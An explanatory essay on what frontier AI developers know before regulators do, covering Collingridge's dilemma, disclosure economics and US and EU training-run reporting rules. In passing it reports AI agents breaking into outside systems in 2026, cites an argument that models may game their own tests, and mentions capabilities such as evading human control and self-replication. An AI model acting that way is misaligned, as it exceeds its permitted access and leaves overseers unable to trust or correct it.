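# What AI developers know and overseers do not, at each stage of frontier AI development

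## The dilemma of control, the stages of development and who knows what

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies build such models, because the work takes so much computing power, capital and specialised skill. These companies find out what a model can do, and what went wrong while they were building it, before regulators or the public do. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. Here the party that lacks them is often an overseer, which is anyone outside the company whose job is to check it, such as a regulator, government tester or independent evaluator.

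*The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, gives the best-known account of why timing matters in controlling technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a statement of the first half of this dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

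The first half of the dilemma is an information problem, because the effects of a technology depend on what people build with it and how they adjust their lives around it, which nobody can observe in advance. The second half is a power problem. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, which makes it hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the technology also attracts groups with an interest in its survival. Its example is the car. Governments began to clean up exhaust fumes only when millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

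Collingridge measured the second problem by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports that he found this cost high where projects had long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier models share at least the heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless, and he wanted societies to prefer technologies whose errors they could correct.

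Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", a weakness that Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. These terms can be defined more exactly for frontier AI, because the models pass through recognisable stages.

### From plan to public use

When planning a model, the company decides how much computing power to use, reserves the chips and chooses the data. The usual measure of size is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, in the training run, the computation that produces the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought in *Frontier AI Regulation* that 10^26 FLOP would probably exceed every run up to that time. At this stage, the company can forecast the model's loss, roughly its error rate at its training task, fairly well, because loss has tended to fall smoothly as developers add computing power,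 data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is much harder to predict which particular skills will come with a given loss.

Pre-training takes weeks or months. The model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, while staff watch the loss curve and save checkpoints, copies of the model that they can test along the way. Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Anderljung and colleagues mention modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge a dispute over whether such jumps are real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. A company that wants to use this method must decide before the run or pay for another one.

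In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and human feedback to turn the raw model into a usable product, and trains it to refuse harmful requests. The developer can redo this stage without repeating pre-training, and in doing so learns how often the refusals fail.

Internal deployment, the company's use of the model for its own work, often comes before outsiders have any access. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that internal use and small trials already blurred the line between development and deployment. Internal deployment can also overlap with pre-release testing, in which staff and outside testers given early access by the company look for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat the safeguards. The two main government bodies that do this testing are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

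The form of a release determines how reversible it is. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters that strangers have copied. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the parameters. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites.

After release, customers keep changing what the model can do by training it further on their own data, connecting it to tools and finding better ways to prompt it. The developer collects usage logs, which *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes as the primary source on how a system behaves in use.

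The costs in the last column are a rough ordering, with no common unit behind them.

| Stage | What can be known | Who has it | Who can change course | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and computing power | Size of the run, chips, data plan, forecast of the loss | Developer; chip and cloud suppliers see part | Developer | Low: revise the plan |
| Pre-training | Loss curve, checkpoint scores | Developer | Developer | Moderate: lost weeks and computing power |
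| Post-training | Failed refusals, safety problems, effect of fixes | Developer | Developer | Moderate: repeat this stage only |
| Internal deployment | Logs of staff use, misbehaviour on real tasks | Developer | Developer | Moderate, and rising as staff come to rely on the model |
| Pre-release testing | Safety test results, success rate of attacks on safeguards | Developer; outside testers, as far as their access goes | Developer; testers can advise | Moderate: a late launch, ground lost to rivals |
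| Release | Launch documents, first public tests | Developer, customers, regulators, press | Developer; regulators where the law gives them power | High; prohibitive once the parameters are public |
| After release | Usage logs, incidents, new uses and failures | Developer has the logs; users know their own cases; regulators know what reaches them | Developer; regulators; the public only indirectly | Highest: people and businesses depend on the model |

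### Three actors in place of one

The dilemma is usually described as if a single party, "society", goes through this whole sequence. In Collingridge's own formulation, as quoted by Genus and Stirling, a technology "can be controlled" early on, but "not enough can be known". The formulation does not specify who controls or who knows. According to Liebert and Schmidt, the dilemma rests on three assumptions, one about time, one about knowledge, and one about actors and power.

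Recent writing on AI tends to treat the government as the party that lacks knowledge. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), "policymakers" must act amid uncertainty about capabilities and effects. *Both eyes open* (2023) predicts that governments will know little about new AI capabilities until the technology is entrenched, and will then struggle to influence who controls the market. This is a fair description of a government's position but a poor description of a company's when it has a half-trained model and checkpoint scores. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki gives a more accurate account, in which either nobody knows the early consequences well or only the people close to the development work do.

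The dilemma differs for each actor. A developer gets test results while it can still change the model by instructing its own staff. It still faces part of the dilemma, because it must choose the training data before it knows what the model will do, and money already spent and fear of rivals make it reluctant to stop. A regulator usually learns at release or later, when acting may mean taking a product away from people who use it. The public learns last, mostly from launch announcements and news of incidents. People can stop using the product, complain or vote, but these direct means of control are weak.

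Collingridge would probably not have objected to this division. Genus and Stirling show that he wanted to shift influence over technology from incumbent interests to people who are usually left out of decisions, and that he saw official secrecy as one obstacle. They also find that authors cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments.

Even when a developer knows about a risk early and can act early, others need to know too, because the developer may have too little incentive to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular private parties, while the harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone. A company that postpones a launch by two months bears most of the loss from the delay, but would have borne only part of the harm that the delay averts.

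The same article treats knowledge and control as separate conditions. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of rare, severe accidents was poor but control was strong, partly because technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised systems. Before release, frontier AI resembles them in that few companies develop it. After release, it is more like the smartphone, one of the article's hard cases, whose risks depend on what a great many users decide to do. (The article predates today's frontier models and lists AI among the technologies too loosely defined to regulate easily as one thing.) If the comparison holds, outside control would be easiest before release, when outsiders know least.

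### Private information and shared uncertainty

Some of what an overseer does not know is private information, which the developer has. The rest is shared uncertainty, which is what nobody knows yet, including the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes information asymmetries from gaps in the science. Its examples of information asymmetries are the data that developers used, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations.

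Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, is a simple example of private information. DeepMind announced it in December 2021, but Anderljung and colleagues report that, judging by the model's documentation, the company had developed it by December 2020. For about a year, DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests and did not tell the public, though it could have done so in one sentence.

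GPT-3 is an example of shared uncertainty. Years after its first release, a user discovered that one nonsensical string of letters made the model malfunction. There was no earlier record of the fault, and there is no evidence that OpenAI knew of it, so even the most candid launch report would have left it out.

Through disclosure, overseers can learn only what developers already know. Disclosure can still help indirectly with what nobody knows yet. A developer knows which tests it skipped and how far it trusts the ones it ran, and an overseer who learns this can ask for more testing, which then produces the new knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law in roughly these terms: regulating too early may entrench bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed, so the law's purpose is to generate evidence that better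 informs the choice.

Some ignorance fits neither category neatly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that developers have tacit knowledge which may be hard to convey even under a duty to share it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a regulator that can only query a model from outside must judge it by a finite sample of its answers. More access would reduce that problem, but an outsider without enough computing power or the right software tools may still be unable to run the analysis, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* counts both as sources of asymmetry in their own right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the systems' capabilities may outgrow the overseers' capacity to understand them. Disclosure alone would not help in that case, especially if the model can game its tests.

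Even good information is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) describes reliable information as close to necessary for good governance but far from sufficient. Suppose a checkpoint test in the sixth week of a training run shows that the model gives real help with making a pathogen. A manager with authority over the run can stop it and lose six weeks of computing. A regulator with no power over training can only try to persuade that manager. Readers of a report published after release may learn of the result when copies of the model are already on other people's machines.

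Legal powers can also depend on information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that companies use only in-house: regulators may not compel information until they have established that a system falls under the law, but they need that information to establish it.

### When the developer does not know either

The companies' knowledge is easy to exaggerate. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, emphasise how often models surprise their makers. They consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model for everything it might do well. They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only when a million people have access to the model. Asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance markedly, and some of the 2026 incidents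 in which AI agents broke into outside systems surprised the agents' own developers. If developers and overseers are both uncertain about most of what matters, a duty to disclose will mainly produce documents about things that nobody understands.

The timing of releases is another reason for doubt. If a company releases a model a few weeks after training ends, it has only a few weeks' head start on everyone else in learning about the finished model, and a regulator would hardly have time to read a report before the launch.

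The point about surprise is strong for capabilities that emerge in use, but it has little bearing on the earlier rows of the table. A developer knows that its own training run exists, how much computing power it reserved and which tests it carried out. A short gap between the end of training and release shortens only the end of the developer's lead, because the company has watched the checkpoints for weeks or months and knew the plan before that. The short gap is also a reason for an overseer to want information sooner, since a report at the end of training leaves almost no time to act. An outsider can hardly estimate how large the private part is relative to the shared part without first seeing the private part.

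## What economic theory says about withheld information, 1970 to 2026

Economists have asked since at least 1970 whether sellers who know more than their buyers will reveal what they know when no law requires it. Their examples are cars, apples and company shares, but the same reasoning applies when a developer knows how dangerous its AI model is and an overseer does not.

### The market for lemons

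*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. Buyers will pay only 0.75 for one of these, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because more owners then keep their better cars. At any price, the average quality of the cars on sale is half the price, so buyers will pay only three quarters of the price and no cars are sold.

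Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge quality by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who provided it. Similarly, if outsiders cannot tell carefully tested AI models from carelessly tested ones, a developer that pays for careful tests shares the good reputation with its competitors.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Even partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems. The experimenters supplied that disclosure, so the experiment did not test whether sellers who could prove their claims would disclose the information voluntarily.

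### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a seller who cannot lie will disclose what he knows about his product's quality. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box, which can hold up to 100. He may not lie about the number, but may say as little as he likes. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if he is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about salesmen, because buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

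The argument works in steps, which are easier to see with many firms. Suppose each AI firm knows its own model's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, the risks are spread evenly across the scale, and every firm wants to look safe.

1. If all the firms are silent, the overseer assumes the average risk, 0.5, for each of them. Every firm with a risk below 0.5 gains by publishing.
2. The firms that are still silent now have risks between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Those below 0.75 gain by publishing.
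3. The average among the silent firms rises to 0.875, more firms publish, and so on until only a firm with the worst possible risk has nothing to gain.

This process is called unravelling. If AI developers behaved this way, a law against lying would be enough, and a duty to disclose would add nothing. Grossman chose his assumptions with this comparison in mind, and they are strong. He assumes that outsiders can check every claim at no cost and that they know the seller has the information.

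The cost of disclosure must also be low. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can be an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone) exactly when every firm, after paying the cost of disclosing, would do at least as well as if it had revealed the worst possible news for free. A small cost therefore need not stop the unravelling, but there may be other equilibria in which some firms stay silent. An AI developer's costs also may not be small if its disclosure would help rivals copy its methods or help criminals misuse the model.

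### When the firm may not have tested

The assumption that outsiders know whether the firm has information is the most doubtful one for AI. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can hold back information that would not help a competitor, such as earnings forecasts, because shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

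To apply the idea to AI risk, suppose as before that the risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, a firm has tested its model and knows the risk exactly. It can then publish the result or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. A firm that has not tested has nothing to publish and cannot prove that it has not tested.

Let t be the overseer's estimate of the risk of a silent firm. A tested firm publishes if its risk is below t, since publishing then makes it look safer than silence would, and otherwise it keeps quiet. So there are two kinds of silent firm:

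- untested firms, which make up a share 1 − p of all firms and have an average risk of 1/2;
- tested firms with a risk above t, which make up a share p(1 − t) of all firms and have an average risk of (1 + t)/2.

If the overseer reasons correctly, t must equal the average risk of the two kinds together:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

The top simplifies to (1 − pt²)/2 and the bottom to 1 − pt. Multiplying out gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. This quadratic has two roots, but one of them is greater than 1 and so cannot be a risk. The other is

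t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

With p = 0.6, t is about 0.61, so the riskiest 39 per cent of tested firms stay silent. Their average risk is about 0.81, but the overseer estimates it at 0.61 because it cannot tell them apart from firms that have not tested. The untested firms are worse off as a result, since the overseer also estimates their risk at 0.61, although it averages 0.5.

| Probability that a firm has tested (p) | Threshold (t) | Tested firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
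|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 46% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 39% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

Concealment declines slowly as testing spreads. Even if 99 per cent of firms have tested, the riskiest 9 per cent of those can still keep quiet, and an overseer most needs to hear from these firms. The unravelling is complete only when every firm has tested (p = 1).

Jung and Kwon's article also describes how outsiders can sometimes catch a firm that has withheld a result. Suppose a firm knows that its risk is 0.7 and doesn't disclose it. Bad news from another source then raises the overseer's estimate to 0.8. The firm now gains by publishing its 0.7, but if the test is dated before the news, everyone can see that the firm already had the result.

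An overseer is much better off just knowing that a test took place, because p is then 1 for that firm and its silence is no longer ambiguous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a contract clause that would have this effect. The developer could block publication of an outside assessor's findings, but the assessment's purpose and dates would still become public.

### Duties to disclose and the incentive to test

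A duty to publish test results is the obvious remedy for withholding them, though a firm can escape it by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called this effect paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". California has since enacted a disclosure law for frontier developers.

The worked example shows why. Under the voluntary rule, with p = 0.6, the overseer puts an untested firm's risk at 0.61. If the firm tests, it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so the overseer's estimate will be about 0.42 on average. Testing therefore lowers the firm's estimated risk by an average of 0.19. If the law instead makes firms publish every result, and they obey, the overseer knows that a silent firm has not tested and puts its risk at 0.5. A firm that tests will get an estimate between 0 and 1, but the average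 is again 0.5, so paying for a test does not improve the firm's reputation on average.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was less worried about this. He distinguished information that only gives foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. The gain of 0.19 comes entirely from choosing what to publish and makes no model safer. In Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information, and requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. A seller who can use a test's results to improve the product still has a reason to run the test. AI developers can often improve a model this way, by repeating post-training or adding safeguards.

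Shavell's conclusion probably carries over to AI only in part. A seller can expect buyers to pay more for a better product, but much of the benefit of a safer AI model goes to people who pay the developer nothing. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a later reply to this line of research, raises another difficulty. It finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. This is likely to be the normal case in an AI company. Staff who have worked with a model for weeks will have a fair idea of which test would go badly, and if they have to publish the results, they have the most reason to skip that test.

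Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason to withhold information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and says there is no reason AI should be different. Participants at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours for developers that report risks early.

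A more direct response is to make the testing compulsory too. A firm that reports nothing is then breaking the law, even if it never ran the test. But somebody has to specify the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate if sellers choose, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. However, a planner can set a standard only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, such as AI help with biological weapons. If only the developer's staff suspect a danger, the developer still has an incentive to avoid finding out.

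### When rivals are listening

The theories above treat disclosure as involving only a firm and the people who judge it. But rival developers read the same publications, and what they learn may change how they behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first released it as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

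Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

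In this model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. To see how, suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose s = 0.5. A team's expected payoff is its chance of winning, which is one half when both choose the same s, multiplied by s. If a team cuts s by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by about d, which adds about d × s to its expected payoff. But it also receives d less whenever it wins, which subtracts about d/2. The gain and loss balance when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half.

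If everyone instead knows both capabilities, the weaker team, which gets nothing unless it wins, will drop almost all its precautions if that would put it in front. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its precautions no greater than its lead. With milder enmity it can take more precautions, up to the lead divided by e. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the leader's precautions average one third and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

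Most of the harm comes from close races. In about a fifth of cases the lead is below 0.1, and disaster is then more than 90 per cent likely. In a quarter of cases the lead is above 0.5, and the race is safer than when nobody knew anything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find two opposing effects in a model of competing states, which compete less if they discover that they are far apart. Whether information is dangerous therefore depends on how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth.

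In a laboratory experiment on such races, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race and the history of play explained their unsafe choices better than their general attitude to risk did. These were exploratory analyses of a stylised game, so they give the race model only modest support.

If the race model is even roughly right, it matters a good deal whether a developer tells a government in confidence or tells everyone. A government that learns how capable a company's next model is can prepare for it without alerting a rival two months behind. But complete secrecy removes the public pressure that makes unravelling work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that when nothing about a review becomes public, outsiders cannot judge its quality and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious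 problems.

A sensible compromise would depend on what the information is about. The race model gives a reason to keep capability scores and release plans from rivals, but no comparable reason to hide that a test took place or to hide proof that a company is keeping up its precautions. Transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, according to the paper on the race experiment. The workshop participants also favoured tiers, with general findings for a wide audience and sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. But confidential reporting helps only if the government keeps the secret and does not start to race itself, as governments do in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

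### Models of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Few formal models apply these ideas directly to AI companies. The closest is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two labs each have a private warning system and decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab their evidence. A lab's incentive is the reverse of the one in Dye's model, because it may want to make the danger look worse than it is so that a frightened rival slows down. The rival knows this and discounts the warning, so the labs fail to act together even on compelling evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A government tester with access to both labs might do some of this verification, although the rival would then have to trust the tester.

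*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, even a real but limited disaster does little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changes the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability.

Unravelling can also hurt the side that discloses. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong. If the defender is strong, the adviser announces it and the attacker stays away. An attacker who hears nothing therefore infers weakness. On average the defender does worse than it would with no adviser, because the adviser cannot credibly promise to keep quiet. Computer security at AI companies may work the same way. If the well-protected companies publish proof of their defences, thieves will infer that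 the others are weaker.

The older theory fits AI developers badly in several places. The claim "this model is safe" can't be checked like a count of apples. It is closer to another of Grossman's examples, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to check. For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman proposed a warranty against some visible failure, such as a car breaking down. No developer could honour a full warranty against a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed everything it owns. Developers may also slant what they report, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares them to financial firms that game their stress tests. Some recent economic models assume these problems away. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the regulator sets a minimum safety standard with strict penalties,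 which presupposes that it can tell who has met the standard. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* addresses the problem more directly by examining when a regulator that can only query a model could shift the burden of proof onto the company.

Dye's overseer knows that the firm exists, has a product and may have tested it. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators cannot find out independently that a model exists if a company uses it only in-house. They therefore cannot infer anything from the company's silence, and they have no value of p to put into the formula. A company that has tested its model also knows less than Dye's firm, because failing to elicit dangerous behaviour does not prove that a better attempt would fail.

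AI companies also face several audiences, which may disagree about what counts as good news. Grossman could rank every product by what buyers would pay for it. But a high score on a hacking test may impress investors and alarm a regulator. A company might publish the score to impress investors or hide it to avoid alarming the regulator, so an outsider who sees no score cannot easily tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of the model's hacking ability.

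Perhaps the most important difference is that buyers in these models can punish silence by paying less. An overseer may suspect the worst of a silent developer but have no power to act, in which case the developer loses little by staying silent.

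## Reporting training runs to government, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document at the end of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It released the model on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). In the seven months between, OpenAI and the outside testers it had picked could study a model that considerably outperformed existing ones, and no US law required the company to tell the government that the model existed.

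### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a good deal about what the model could do, including its scores on about thirty exams, but very little about how it was made. The technical report leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report's charts show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers cannot work out the total. Fortune (2023) reported that when Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was asked how OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to make things up, he said "We just teach it not to hallucinate", though two colleagues gave slightly more detail.

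OpenAI itself could use the missing numbers to forecast how good the model would be. Shortly after training began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power and c is the loss that more computing power cannot remove.

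Before training ended, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were largely accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other skills were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. An official who knew about the run could have asked for these forecasts, incomplete as they were, while OpenAI was still training the model.

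In July 2023, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford told the White House science office that regulators needed more visibility into frontier development and that developers should have to report training runs above a certain size (*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). OpenAI's refusal to publish even the size of GPT-4 had just shown that governments could not rely on companies to volunteer such facts. The researchers suggested starting with a voluntary pilot in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would share their computing use and capability test results before and during training.

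### Executive Order 14110

President Biden skipped the pilot and made reporting compulsory. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. One fell on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. They had to keep the government informed about:

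- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sabotage and intrusion;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Under the other duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

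The order defines a dual-use foundation model largely by what it can do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. Nobody can apply this definition to a run that has not started, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Secretary set other conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA. For clusters, it was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

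The government would have learned the most about danger from the test results on the list, but section 4.2 required companies only to report tests, not to run them. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write testing guidelines. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had done no such tests had no results to report, a weakness in disclosure duties that Matthews and Postlewaite had identified four decades earlier.

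Congress had not passed a law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department later argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would need advanced models in aircraft, radar and cybersecurity, so the government must know who is building them and whether they are reliable and secure. It said the government must also prepare for enemies who use such models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the order, saying that worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and lost jobs drove it, while its powers came from a Cold War defence law. Relying on the Act also made the reporting duty fragile, because Biden had created it by order and a later president could end it the same way.

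The order provided for one source of information besides the developer. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help carry out cyberattacks.

### The proposed quarterly rule and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning such models. On 11 September, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to create a permanent reporting system.

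Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The same requirement would apply to large computing clusters, and BIS raised the network speed threshold for these to 300 gigabits per second. BIS would reply with questions about training plans, security, test results and any other risks to national security. The company would have 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report could stop reporting after confirming this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

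For an overseer, the six-month look-ahead was probably the most valuable part, because it reached back to the planning stage.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code notes published by Counsel Stack, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the same date. BIS's reporting rule never got beyond a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expands government oversight of advanced models only on a voluntary basis.

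Very little is public about what companies reported. BIS wrote that it had collected information through the January survey and mentioned companies that had completed it, so some evidently answered. It did not publish their names, their number or any of their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

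Companies may have given the government few answers about finished models. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) likewise described the order's reporting requirements as covering systems more advanced than any in existence. So the government probably learned more about plans, security and data centres than about the capabilities of any model. The reporting duty was meant to give early warning, so it had to be in place before the models arrived.

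### The European duty to notify

The European Union set its reporting duty by statute, in the AI Act, with a threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a run cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were then developing such models. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, along with duties on risk assessment and incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

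The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, but the company can argue at the same time that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, it can designate the model as such.

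A European notification can therefore be little more than a name and a number, whereas the American order also asked about security and test results. The European duty also has a possible gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that this makes it unclear whether the Act's duties cover unreleased models at all. The phrase "becomes known" suggests that they do, at least for a model the company intends to sell, because requiring notice before a model crosses the threshold would make little sense if the duty began only at launch. The gap is more serious for a model that a company plans to keep for its own use.

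There appears to be no public count of the notifications. Article 52 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give outsiders a rough idea of the number. The Commission has also asked providers for information beyond what the notifications contain. In late August 2026 it confirmed that it had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, more than 30 in all. According to 虎嗅网, the first request concerned systemic risk.

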